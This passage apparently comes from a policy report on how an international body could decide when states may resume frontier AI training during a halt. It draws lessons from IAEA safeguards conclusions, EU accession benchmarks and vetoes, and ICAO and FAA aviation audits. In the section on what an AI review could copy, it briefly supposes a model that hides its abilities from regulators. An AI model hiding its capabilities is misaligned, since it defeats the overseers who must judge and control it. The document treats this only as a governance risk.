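The main reward for the broader conclusion is *integrated safeguards*. The IAEA combines its powers under the two agreements and can inspect declared sites less often or less intensively, because it is more confident that the state is hiding nothing elsewhere. Integrated safeguards do not start immediately. The United Arab Emirates, Paraguay, Nicaragua and Lesotho all had the conclusion for 2023 but were not yet on the agency's list of states under integrated safeguards. For 2024, the list included 71 of the 75 states with the conclusion, according to JAEA,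 Japan's atomic energy research agency.

Governments also seem to value the publicity. Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE nuclear facilities used for "peaceful purposes," report concludes* described the 2024 finding as the IAEA's highest level of assurance, which the UAE had received for the third year running.

A state does not need the broader conclusion to run reactors. Argentina and Brazil operate nuclear power stations without an Additional Protocol, and Mexico operates a station although the IAEA had not finished evaluating the country for 2023. National regulators license reactors, and a state does not have to shut them down if it fails to get the conclusion. A qualification to resume frontier training would matter far more to governments, and they would presumably argue much harder over the result.

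The broader conclusion concerns whether a country is using nuclear material for weapons, not whether its reactors are safe. Japan had it in March 2011, when three reactors melted down at Fukushima after an earthquake and tsunami. A readiness review for AI would need to check both whether a country is following the rules and whether its training is safe, because an honest government with open data centres could still let a company train a model that nobody knew how to control.

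### How long states have waited

Japan's Additional Protocol entered into force in 1999, and the country first received the broader conclusion for 2003. Its large nuclear industry probably made the evaluation more work, but Japan had long experience of inspections.

South Korea brought its protocol into force in 2004. That year it disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in the 1980s without telling the IAEA. The Board expressed concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. Inspectors followed up, and South Korea first received the broader conclusion for 2007, despite the violations it had admitted.

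The people designing an AI review would have to decide whether to be equally forgiving. If a government revealed a secret training run from early in the halt, its rivals might demand that it wait years longer to restart. A longer wait would give every other government with something to admit a reason to keep quiet, even if the wait seemed fair.

Other states have waited much longer. Morocco's protocol took effect in 2011, but the country did not receive the conclusion until 2024. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up a secret weapons programme, and the next year it signed an Additional Protocol, which the IAEA said gave inspectors greater authority to verify the country's nuclear programme. Libya was still among the 62 states whose evaluations for 2023 were unfinished. Civil war and divided government have probably made inspections there difficult.

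If training methods kept improving about threefold a year, as they have historically, then after even four years, training a model that had been at the compute threshold would take about 81 times less computation. Reviewers would have to keep updating the standard as they worked, and a state that was close to passing might then have more to do.

### How the finding lapses without a vote

The IAEA makes a new finding for every calendar year, so an earlier broader conclusion does not carry over automatically. If the staff cannot reach the conclusion again, the state does not have it for that year. No one has to propose withdrawing it, and the state's allies on the Board cannot vote to keep it.

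States have lost the broader conclusion at least twice. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) mentions in its summary, without naming the country, that staff could not repeat the conclusion for one state that had held it. Lesotho received the conclusion for the first time for 2023, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, but the total number of states with it remained 74, so at least one other state must have lost it.

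Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion for 2020 or 2025. As of June 2022, no IAEA inspector had visited a research reactor in Crimea since Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014, according to the European Union's *EU statement at the IAEA Board of Governors* (2022). Inspectors had also made only one visit to check nuclear material in the part of eastern Ukraine outside government control. In its *Statement of the delegation of Ukraine at the UN General Assembly*, Ukraine's Permanent Mission to the UN said the occupation was the only reason the country had not received the conclusion for 2020. Ukrainian diplomat Yuriy Vitrenko called it unprecedented for one member to stop the agency from doing its job on another member's territory, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA has no access to control of nuclear material*.

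Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 made access harder still. Inspectors have continued to work in Ukraine, and the EU noted that they found nothing in 2025 to suggest Ukraine was making weapons. But the IAEA could not verify some of the material Ukraine had previously declared, for reasons outside its control.

Russia also tried to get the IAEA to stop listing a nuclear site near Sevastopol under Ukraine. According to The Moscow Times' *Despite Russian Protests, UN Nuclear Report to Label Crimea as Ukraine*, the Board approved an annual report that kept the listing despite the objection. This let the agency continue treating Crimea as part of Ukraine, but it did not get inspectors into the site.

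Ukraine has kept operating nuclear power stations without the broader conclusion. If a state's AI qualification lapsed in the same way, it would have to stop frontier training, so a hostile neighbour could force it to stop by occupying one data centre and keeping inspectors out. The rules could excuse a state that had lost control of a site, but a dishonest government might then pretend to have lost control of a place where it was hiding chips. The judging body would therefore need to know who actually controlled the site.

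### The dispute over judging the whole state

The IAEA traditionally planned inspections largely by type of facility, so similar reactors in different countries received similar attention. Under its *state-level* approach, staff look at a country's nuclear activities as a whole and decide where a secret weapons programme would be most likely to succeed. Supporters of the change, including the United States and the European Union, thought inspectors spent too much time counting material in countries where there was little reason to worry.

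Russia led the opposition between 2012 and 2014. It wanted to know who had authorised the approach and argued that judging a state as a whole gave the staff room for political bias. The use of intelligence was especially contentious because a government might pass the IAEA false or selective information about a rival, and the accused state might not be allowed to see the evidence. Several other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, shared some of these concerns.

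The agency explained its plans in a report in August 2013 and, after consulting governments, in a longer supplement the next year. It promised that the approach would not change any state's legal rights or duties. IAEA staff still use information from other governments, which they can hardly ignore altogether, since a state that has hidden a facility will not report it.

The IAEA has since made the method more standardised. For each state, IAEA staff estimate how long it would take to get enough material for a weapon by each plausible route. Routes of two years or less count as near-term and tend to receive more attention, especially if they involve plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them. The evaluation group then chooses which sites to inspect, how often and how closely. Several levels of management review the plan before the head of the safeguards department approves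 it.

By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. For almost all of them, the expected number of inspections and other visits each year stayed the same or fell. Experts from several governments, including some Russians, helped define the standard estimates.

A body judging which states qualify to resume frontier AI training could use a similar method, estimating how quickly each state could complete a forbidden training run with the chips it was believed to have. Publishing the method in advance would make favouritism easier to spot. But some of the best evidence about hidden data centres would probably come from American or Chinese intelligence, each reporting on its main rival.

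### What would be harder with AI

The countries with the most advanced nuclear weapons are outside the system that produces the broader conclusion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to accept comprehensive safeguards. They voluntarily let inspectors into some facilities. Each state gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, the agency selects sites from it, and the state can withdraw material from safeguards under agreed rules. In 2023 the IAEA inspected material at only ten facilities across all five countries.

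None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has received the broader conclusion. The five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states have Additional Protocols, but the IAEA uses them partly to gather information that helps it judge other countries. India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks only on particular facilities and items. North Korea has not allowed any inspections since April 2009.

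An AI scheme would have to start with the United States and China, which the IAEA's broader conclusion does not cover. They are the states most likely to want an early restart, and they also have the most to gain from breaking the halt. The IAEA's record with Japan or South Korea gives only limited guidance on how an international body could inspect the United States and China. Japan depended on a powerful ally for protection and on foreign suppliers for uranium, so it had more reason to tolerate an inspector's awkward questions than either of them would.

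Another difficulty is that the IAEA usually publishes its findings several months after the year they cover. If a company started a training run in January 2025, a report on the same schedule would not mention it until June 2026, and the company could have finished the model long before then. Reviewers would need to catch a dangerous run while it was still going, so a yearly evaluation could only supplement monitoring during training.

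The biggest physical difference from AI is that inspectors can weigh nuclear material. In 2025 the IAEA was still asking Iran about uranium missing from the accounts of experiments between 1995 and 2000. Taking eight kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves it eight kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre much as they count fuel rods, but an accurate count would not reveal that an employee had left with the weights on a hard drive.

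## EU accession: conditions before entry and weak leverage after it

A country that fails the European Union's review cannot join, whereas one that fails to get the IAEA's broader conclusion can still run its reactors. The EU's review also covers far more, from food hygiene to the independence of judges, and candidates have rewritten large parts of their law to pass it. The EU has had less success in making governments keep to the same standards once they are members.

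### Conditions and benchmarks

EU leaders set the basic conditions at a summit in Copenhagen in 1993. A candidate needs:

- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities;
- a working market economy that can cope with competition inside the EU;
- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the whole body of EU law.

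These *Copenhagen criteria* are too general to check directly, so negotiators divide EU law into 33 subjects, or *chapters*, such as taxation, fisheries and public procurement. The candidate has to adopt the law as it stands and can negotiate mainly over extra time for the expensive parts. Since 2020 the EU has grouped the chapters into six *clusters*. The "fundamentals" cluster, which includes the courts and the fight against corruption, opens first and closes last.

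Within the chapters, the EU sets three kinds of *benchmark*:

- An *opening benchmark* is something the candidate must do before talks on a subject begin. Montenegro, for example, had to write detailed action plans for reforming its courts and police.
- *Interim benchmarks* come partway through the two chapters on the rule of law. Ukraine and Moldova cannot formally complete any chapter until they have dealt with theirs, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Hungary lifts block on further progress for Ukraine, Moldova EU membership bids*.
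- A *closing benchmark* is what the candidate must have finished before a chapter ends, usually a law in force and an office capable of applying it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks the benchmarks and reports on every candidate each year, but it cannot move a candidate forward. The governments of all 27 member states must agree to start the talks, to open and close each part of them, and to admit the country at the end. When the EU opened and closed 33 negotiating chapters one at a time, any government had 66 chances to block a candidate. The EU now opens the chapters in six clusters but still closes each chapter separately. Every member state must then ratify the accession treaty.

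This division lets outsiders compare the two verdicts. If the Commission has found that a candidate meets the conditions and a government still objects, the government probably has a reason unrelated to those conditions.

### Montenegro's fourteen years of talks

Montenegro, which has about 630,000 people, applied in December 2008 and began talks in June 2012. Some chapters have taken it far longer than others.

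| Chapter | Opened | Provisionally closed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and research | December 2012 | December 2012 | Same day |
| Competition | June 2020 | July 2026 | 6 years |
| Regional policy | June 2017 | November 2026 | More than 9 years |
| Public procurement | December 2013 | June 2025 | More than 11 years |
| Taxation | March 2015 | November 2026 | More than 11 years |
| Judiciary and fundamental rights | December 2013 | Still open on 19 November 2026 | Almost 13 years so far |

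The two rule-of-law chapters had a total of 83 interim benchmarks. Some required new laws or the selection of judges on merit. Others required a *track record* of investigations and convictions in corruption cases, including cases against senior people. A parliament can pass an anti-corruption law quickly, but convictions that survive an appeal take years to accumulate.

Commission officials look at statutes, appointments, court statistics and the findings of visiting experts, and they also give credit for plans. PISM's *Montenegro has closed most of the chapters in its EU accession negotiations* (2026), from a Polish research institute, lists some of what they recognised: an anti-corruption strategy for 2024–2028, a judicial reform strategy for 2024–2027, and new laws on prosecutors and on the council that oversees judges. A strategy is evidence of what a government intends, but it is little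 help in judging whether a prosecutor would charge a minister.

Montenegro closed no negotiation chapters between June 2017 and December 2024. Two governments fell in 2022, and for several months the Constitutional Court had too few judges to function. In mid-2024 the Commission issued a positive interim assessment, which allowed closings to resume. By 19 November 2026 Montenegro had closed 25 chapters, up from three (The Brussels Times, *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed*, 2026).

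In its report of 4 November 2026, the Commission found that Montenegro met every closing benchmark, although 12 chapters were still open that day. EU governments closed four of them within about two weeks. The roadmap left justice, fundamental rights and the environment until the end, according to Libnanews' *Montenegro* (2026).

It is unclear how much of the sudden progress came from better courts. The government that took office in 2023 was more stable and passed more reforms. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made EU members much more eager to admit new countries, and both sides were aiming for the end of 2026. In December 2025 Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, still thought the hardest part lay ahead, according to EEAS's *EU and Montenegro provisionally close another five chapters in accession negotiations*. Eleven months later, her staff declared that the benchmarks had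 been met.

A closed chapter is provisional until the EU and the candidate have settled all of them, and the EU can reopen an old one. The Commission hopes for a treaty signature in June 2027, and Montenegro wants to join in 2028. Croatia could still delay Montenegro's entry. In October it presented a list of disputes that it wants to settle first, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Nächstes EU-Mitglied* (2026). The two countries have long argued about their sea border and the ownership of a naval training ship, among other things.

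### Vetoes over other disputes

North Macedonia has had more trouble with its neighbours. It became a candidate in 2005, and the Commission recommended starting talks in 2009. Greece blocked them for almost a decade because the country, then called Macedonia, shared its name with a Greek region. The two governments agreed on a new name in 2018, and North Macedonia changed its constitution to adopt it.

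France then blocked the talks in 2019, partly because it wanted to reform the accession process first. Bulgaria blocked them in 2020 in an argument over history and whether Macedonian is a separate language from Bulgarian. It relented in 2022 under a compromise that requires North Macedonia to amend its constitution again, this time to mention its Bulgarian minority. The Commission's latest annual review found that North Macedonia still had not done so, according to *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* in The Brussels Times. North Macedonia's government wants a guarantee that no further demands will follow.

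The compromise made one neighbour's demand a condition of the EU's own accession process. The demand is now listed alongside the requirements on courts and customs.

Hungary blocked Ukraine in a similar way. Ukraine applied four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and formally began talks in June 2024, but Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, refused to let the first negotiating cluster open. His successor, Péter Magyar, lifted the 17-month veto in June 2026 after an agreement with Ukraine on the rights of its Hungarian minority, and the cluster opened on 15 June. Moldova had to wait too, because the EU had tied its application to Ukraine's, according to The Brussels Times' *EU, Ukraine officially resume accession negotiations*.

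A second cluster opened in July, but Magyar's government held up the others while it pressed Ukraine for a law on minority education, as UNN's *Hungary lifts veto on advancing Ukraine’s EU accession* (2026) reported. Two more opened on 13 October. On 18 November diplomats told The Kyiv Independent that Hungary had dropped its objection to the last two, which the EU expected to open in December. Hungary had never explicitly given a reason for that final delay. The Commission had already found that Ukraine met the conditions to open every cluster.

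Minority rights are one of the Copenhagen criteria, so Hungary could present its demand about them as a question of readiness. A veto on those grounds is harder to dismiss than Greece's objection to Macedonia's name. In an AI review, a government that wanted to delay a rival would probably cite weak security or poor access for inspectors, and the complaint might sometimes be valid.

The Commission proposed in October 2026 that governments approve the opening of negotiating clusters and other intermediate steps by *qualified majority*, a weighted vote that no single country can block. Starting the talks and admitting the country would still require unanimity. New members might also promise, for a limited period, not to block later candidates over bilateral disputes, according to *ЕК предлага кардинална промяна на политиката на разширяване на ЕС*, a report by the Bulgarian public broadcaster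 БНТ. The member states have not approved these ideas.

### Reversing progress before entry

France's objection in 2019 led the EU to reform its accession process the next year. If a candidate seriously backslides or stops reforming for a long time, the Commission can now propose pausing accession talks in some areas or suspending them entirely. It can also propose reopening closed chapters, cutting funds or withdrawing access to EU programmes. Any member state can ask the Commission to propose these measures.

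The EU does not appear to have used these powers to reopen a chapter or formally suspend a country's talks. Candidates that backslide tend to stall instead. In its latest annual review, the Commission found no substantive progress in Serbia's talks and described Georgia as "a candidate country in name only". Georgia had not begun negotiating on chapters, so there were none to reopen.

Turkey's talks stopped before the reform. They began in 2005, under rules that already allowed suspension. The next year the EU froze eight chapters because Turkey would not open its ports to ships from Cyprus, a member state that Turkey does not recognise. Cyprus and France blocked others. Turkey has opened 16 chapters and closed one, on science and research. The Turkish government jailed journalists and opponents after a failed coup in 2016, and in 2018 EU ministers agreed that no more chapters could open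 or close. Turkey is still officially a candidate.

Governments have had little reason to go further than a standstill. Ending Turkey's candidacy would have required a public decision against a country that was holding back millions of refugees from Europe, while leaving it in place required no decision. The EU risks little by letting an application stall, because a candidate cannot do much harm with a half-finished one. A standstill would work poorly against a state that had already qualified to train frontier models, since that state could keep training while the others failed to reach a decision.

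### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania

Before a country joins, one government can stop it. After it joins, the other governments have to agree before they can take anything away.

Bulgaria and Romania joined in January 2007, although the Commission still had serious doubts about their courts and about corruption. Their accession treaty, signed in 2005, had set the date, but it let the EU postpone entry by a year and impose certain restrictions during the first three years of membership. The EU used neither power and instead set up the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. The Commission gave Bulgaria six benchmarks and Romania four, reported on them regularly, and ended the arrangement only in 2023.

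The mechanism had no fines of its own. In 2008 the Commission froze hundreds of millions of euros meant for Bulgaria over suspected fraud, but under financial rules. Other governments, notably the Netherlands, cited the mechanism's reports when they kept Bulgaria and Romania out of the Schengen area, where people travel without border checks. The two countries became full members of that area only in 2025, although the Commission had said in 2011 that they met the technical conditions.

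Romania shows how uneven the results were. Its prosecutors convicted many senior politicians, and by January 2017 the Commission thought the country was close to finishing the required reforms. A new government then tried to weaken the anti-corruption laws, and hundreds of thousands of people protested. The Commission responded in 2018 with extra recommendations. Its reports probably helped Romanian judges and campaigners, who could quote them against their own government, but had much less effect on ministers willing to ignore them.

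The strongest penalty a member state can face is the loss of its vote under Article 7 of the EU treaty. Every other member state must first agree that the country has seriously and persistently broken the EU's values, so one ally is enough to protect it. The Commission began the procedure against Poland in 2017 and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018, but each government promised to protect the other.

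The Commission closed the Polish case in 2024 after voters replaced the government. Ministers discussed the Hungarian case again on 13 October 2026 without ending it or moving it towards penalties, according to Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

### Withholding money from Hungary

Since 2021 the EU has also had a *conditionality regulation*, which lets governments suspend payments if failings in a member's rule of law endanger the EU's budget. Governments decide by qualified majority, so a single ally could not block a decision against Hungary. In December 2022 they suspended about €6.3 billion because of weak controls on public contracts, corruption and conflicts of interest. They also barred new EU funding commitments to universities that Orbán's government had handed to public-interest trusts, which shut those universities out of the Erasmus+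 exchange programme and Horizon Europe research grants.

The EU withheld other money under separate rules.

| Money for Hungary | Main concern | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €10.2 billion in regional funds | Independence of the courts | Available since December 2023 |
| €6.3 billion in regional funds | Corruption and public contracts | €4.2 billion released; Hungary had lost or reallocated the rest |
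| €10 billion in recovery grants and loans | Unmet reform targets | Revised plan approved in July; payment depended on further checks |
| €2.2 billion in regional funds | Academic freedom | Still blocked |

Only the €6.3 billion came under the conditionality regulation. Smaller sums remained blocked over child protection and asylum law.

In 2022, Orbán's government set up an anti-corruption body, the Integrity Authority, and changed some laws, but the Commission did not think this was enough. After Magyar took office in 2026, his government amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). It strengthened the Authority's powers, required officials to declare their assets more fully, and gave courts more power to review prosecutors' decisions. Hungary also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates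 fraud against the EU budget, according to WAM's *European Commission proposes lifting 2022 measures against Hungary* (2026).

Magyar notified the Commission on 9 September. The Commission recommended lifting the measures two weeks later, and the governments agreed on 13 October. Such speed is good for a government that has reformed, but it also meant that the Commission was mostly judging new rules, because the Authority had barely had time to use its extra powers.

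The suspension lasted almost four years, and the decisive reforms came only after an election. Withholding the money may have helped Magyar win, because Hungary's economy was stagnating and he had campaigned on recovering the funds. But voters had many other reasons to remove Orbán after 16 years, and nobody can neatly separate their effects from that of the suspension.

The Commission announced the release of the €10.2 billion on 13 December 2023, the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Orbán not to veto accession talks with Ukraine. He left the room while the others agreed to start them. The Commission cited Hungary's judicial reforms and denied making a deal, but the European Parliament took it to court over the decision. A body that judges whether countries can resume AI training might also need favours from a state it was reviewing, such as its agreement to extend the halt.

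In October 2026, the Commission proposed keeping more power over new members through a 15-year *institutional safeguard* in future accession treaties. If a new member seriously violated the EU's values, the Commission or other governments could propose penalties, including loss of its vote, which would take effect unless a qualified majority rejected them. Swissinfo's *Bruselas plantea suspender el voto de los nuevos socios* reports that the Commission could also monitor a candidate between the end of talks and entry, and postpone entry as a last resort.

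Under this voting rule, a new member would need many allies, rather than one, to escape a penalty. The Commission circulated draft legal wording later that month, according to The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026). Montenegro would be the first country to accept such terms. Its Europe minister objects to second-class membership but has not ruled out extra safeguards.

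### When governments comply with conditions

In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier examined how countries in Central and Eastern Europe adopted EU rules before they joined. They argued that a government complies when the reward outweighs the political disadvantages of the reforms and the government believes it will get the reward if it complies and won't otherwise.

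A candidate government should reform if (*p* − *q*) × *R* is greater than *C*, where *R* is the value of membership, *C* is the domestic cost of reform, *p* is the chance of joining after reforming, and *q* is the chance of joining without reforming.

Suppose that *R* is 100 and *C* is 40. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the government gains 80 from reform, which is twice *C*. If neighbours might veto the country anyway and *p* falls to 0.4, the gain is 30, which is less than *C*, so the government does not reform. The gain is also 30 if *p* stays at 0.9 but the EU seems likely to admit the country regardless and *q* rises to 0.6. North Macedonia's problem was a low *p*. Bulgaria and Romania had a high *q* once the treaty had set their entry date.

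Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that countries adopted ordinary EU law faster once membership became a credible prospect. Whether they met the EU's demands for democracy depended more on who was in power. Vladimír Mečiar, Slovakia's prime minister in the 1990s, would have weakened his own hold on power by meeting them. When the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of post-communist countries to start talks, in 1997, he still did not change course. Voters replaced him the next year, and Slovakia caught up in time to join with its neighbours in 2004. Hungary recovered its funds in 2026 in much the same way.

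Sedelmeier's *After Conditionality* (2008) found that in their first four years, new members had a better record than most older members in the EU's legal proceedings over breaches, although he had expected them to neglect EU law once they had joined. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2008), by Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib, examined how four of the new members applied employment rules. It found that they usually put the rules into national law but often failed to enforce them. The two findings are compatible, because the Commission can detect a missing law more easily than a failure to inspect workplaces.

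Martin Mendelski argued in *The EU's Pathological Power* (2015) that EU pressure in south-eastern Europe gave courts more money, staff and modern laws but did not make judges more impartial, and sometimes made matters worse. Rival politicians could use new anti-corruption bodies against each other, and constant legal changes made the law less stable. If he is right, a country could meet more benchmarks while the rule of law they were supposed to measure got weaker in some respects.

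### What an AI review could copy

An AI review could copy the EU's demand for a track record by asking whether a regulator had ever refused a licence, fined a developer or found an undeclared data centre. Such a record would be much better evidence of domestic oversight than a strategy document. During a halt, however, no regulator would have experience supervising legal frontier training, so reviewers would have to rely on how regulators handled smaller runs. A regulator might supervise these competently and still not know what to do with a model that hid its abilities.

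The EU also keeps the fundamentals chapters open until the end of negotiations, so a candidate cannot pass the easier chapters first and put off reforming its courts. An AI scheme could similarly refuse to assess a company's safety case until the state had admitted inspectors and given its regulator the power to stop a training run.

The EU's timetable would be much harder to copy. Montenegro began negotiating more than three years before OpenAI was founded, and its justice chapter is still open. A readiness review could be far quicker because it would cover three tests instead of 33 chapters. But much of Montenegro's delay came from weak governments and from waiting for other countries to agree, and both could delay an AI review too.

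The largest difference is that EU members mostly want the applicant to join. They expect more trade and a safer neighbourhood, and they pay candidates to prepare. Even so, Greece, Bulgaria and Hungary between them delayed two candidates for years over relatively small matters. The United States and China would have far more at stake in each other's restart. If either could veto the other's restart, *p* would be close to zero for both, and neither government would have much reason to spend money on inspectors or open its data centres.

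The United States and China could also refuse the conditions more easily than Montenegro can. Montenegro has 630,000 people and no comparable market to join if the EU rejects it. The United States and China could leave the halt and resume training with their own chips and engineers, so complying would gain them only a lawful restart instead of an unlawful one. Other states would need to make that difference large, perhaps through sanctions, before they could expect either country to accept a fifteen-year probation.

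The EU model fits smaller states better, at least those that import their advanced chips, because Belfield's limit on chip imports would give them a reason to accept benchmarks. Suppliers could keep some leverage after a country qualifies by delivering the chips in batches, as the EU pays out its funds in instalments. They could not take back delivered chips, but they could withhold the next batch, and the country would know this before it broke the rules.

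## Aviation audits and money-laundering lists: rating a country's regulator

The United States already has a penalty for airlines that resembles withholding the next batch of chips. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides that a foreign aviation regulator is too weak, that country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add more. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, similarly publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses in their money-laundering controls, and banks elsewhere become more cautious about dealing with those countries.

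Aviation audits and money-laundering lists both rate how well a government supervises private firms, and leave oversight of the firms to that government. For that reason, Trager and colleagues borrowed from both in proposing an International AI Organization.

### What an aviation audit scores

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards for international flights. Its auditors check whether each state's regulator can inspect airlines, rather than inspecting the airlines themselves. By January 2025 they had audited 187 states. The audit looks at eight critical elements of safety oversight. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the world averages for 2024.

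| Critical element | What the state needs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, sites and records | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO standards | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | An authority with enough money and staff | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and transport for inspectors | 71.7% |
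| 6. Licensing | Checks on people and firms before they start work | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of licence holders | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | Timely correction of problems, with penalties if necessary | 57.1% |

The auditors work through a standard list of questions. The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. Questions about aircraft manufacturing, for example, do not apply to a country that builds no aircraft.

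ICAO groups the first five elements as things a state must establish and the last three as things it must do. The figures in the table average about 72% for the first group and 65% for the second. States do best at passing an aviation law and worst at making someone fix a problem, but they do better at issuing licences, which is in the second group, than at training staff, which is in the first.

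An overall score can hide this, because good answers about legislation offset bad ones about enforcement. An AI regulator with an excellent statute and no history of stopping a training run could get a respectable average. A readiness review would therefore need a minimum score for each element, or at least for the last three.

Among audits over the past decade that ICAO could compare with an earlier one, 50 gave a higher score, by about 21 points on average, and 39 gave a lower one, by about 15. ICAO credits its audits, along with better technology and other measures, for part of the long fall in fatal accidents. It bases this on comparing actual accidents with a projection from accident rates before 1999, which cannot separate the effect of the audits from that of safer aircraft.

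### Thailand's red flag

ICAO issues a separate warning, the *significant safety concern*, when a state lets someone use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a regulator might let an airline keep flying abroad without having properly checked its operations.

The procedure is quick by the standards of international organisations. Singh explains in *Discussions on SSC and CAP* that an ICAO committee has 15 days to confirm or dismiss a concern that auditors have raised. The state gets 15 days to respond. If its corrections are not enough, ICAO tells other governments, and after 90 days without a solution it puts a red flag beside the country's name on its public website. Each government decides what to do with the information, and ICAO does not order anyone to stop flying.

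ICAO inspected Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation in January 2015 and found 33 significant safety concerns, according to CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017), a timeline from the regulator that later replaced the department. Most were about how Thailand certified its airlines. ICAO warned the government in March and flagged Thailand on 18 June, after the 90 days had passed, as JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015) reported. Other countries restricted Thai airlines that wanted to launch new routes.

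The government broke up the old department in October 2015 and created the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), with its own regulatory powers. CAAT brought in advisers from a subsidiary of the British regulator. From September 2016 it required every Thai airline that wanted to fly abroad to earn its certificate again. Bangkok Airways was the first to pass, in February 2017. By 1 September 2017 nine airlines had passed, and CAAT suspended the international flights of the rest that day.

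ICAO's inspectors returned that month to check the corrections, and the agency removed the flag on 6 October 2017. CAAT says the number of audit findings had fallen only from 572 to 463, so about four-fifths remained. The flag had covered the most dangerous ones. The regulator had also grounded some of the country's own airlines, which was better evidence of its independence than a new law would have been.

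### What an American Category 2 rating blocks

The FAA began assessing foreign regulators after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. It uses ICAO's standards and the same eight elements, but makes its own judgment. A small team, including inspectors and a lawyer, usually spends a week in the country. If the team finds problems, the FAA holds final discussions with the foreign regulator before it announces a result. A country that meets the standards on all eight elements is rated *Category 1*, and a country that fails any of them is rated *Category 2*.

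The consequences are narrow. They follow from the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* and its later policy notices.

| Activity | Under Category 2 |
|---|---|
| Existing flights to the United States by the country's airlines | Continue at the level they had reached at the time of the assessment |
| New or additional flights to the United States by those airlines | Blocked |
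| New *code-shares*, in which an American airline sells seats on the country's flights under its own flight number | Blocked |
| Domestic flights and flights to other countries | Outside the rating |
| American airlines' own flights to the country | Outside the rating |

The effect of a downgrade on existing code-shares is less clear. The FAA says in its general description that they stay at their previous level, but when it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, it said U.S. airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own codes on Mexican-operated flights. Mexico's airlines kept flying to the United States during the downgrade, which ended when the country regained Category 1 in September 2023.

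Thailand's downgrade was harsher in practice. The FAA reassessed the country in July 2015, ended its discussions with the government on 28 October and announced Category 2 on 1 December. Thai Airways had dropped its last American route, from Bangkok to Los Angeles through Seoul, in late October, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2*. No Thai airline had existing US flights to keep, so the limit on new services shut them all out.

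Thailand hoped for an FAA upgrade by 2018 (Shepardson, 2025, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*) but waited until 2025. The FAA started a comprehensive reassessment in November 2024 and listed 36 findings. Its final visit ran from 10 to 12 March 2025, and on the last day both sides signed a record that Thailand had resolved them all. The FAA announced Category 1 on 22 April 2025 (CAAT, *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*), seven and a half years after ICAO had lifted its flag.

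ICAO asked whether Thailand had removed an immediate danger, while the FAA required it to meet the standard on every element. The delay probably also had ordinary causes, including the pandemic and the absence of any Thai airline flying to America that could complain. A country reviewed by several bodies could spend years with a pass from one and a failure from another.

In an AI halt, a freeze at the existing level would favour countries that already had large developers. The United States could fail its review and still let its companies continue their existing work, while a country with no frontier training would have nothing to continue. The freeze would also become looser over time, for the same reason that a fixed compute threshold does.

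The FAA's first assessments found that two-thirds of the regulators it examined fell short. By 2022, 90% of the countries with a rating had Category 1. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) cites this figure as broad evidence that the programme works. Many regulators did improve, but since 2013 the FAA has also dropped countries from the list after four years without flights to the United States, code-shares or significant contact with the agency, which may remove some of the weakest.

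The FAA's 2024 notice *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* proposes shortening the four years to two. The FAA acknowledges in it that leaving an inactive country in Category 2 for a long time can look like an unfair punishment. The proposal would also add an asterisk to a country's Category 1 rating once the FAA tells the country it faces a reassessment, so that travellers know about the doubt before the FAA has settled it.

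The European Union goes further and can ban airlines. In June 2026 its list included 126 airlines from 16 countries whose regulators it considered inadequate, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. A careful airline may suffer for its government's failings, and so might a careful AI company in a country that failed its readiness review.

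### Money laundering: the law and eleven outcomes

Seven large economies created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow its standards, most of them through regional bodies that carry out similar reviews. Assessors from other countries study a country's laws, visit for about two weeks and write a report, which the members discuss before adopting.

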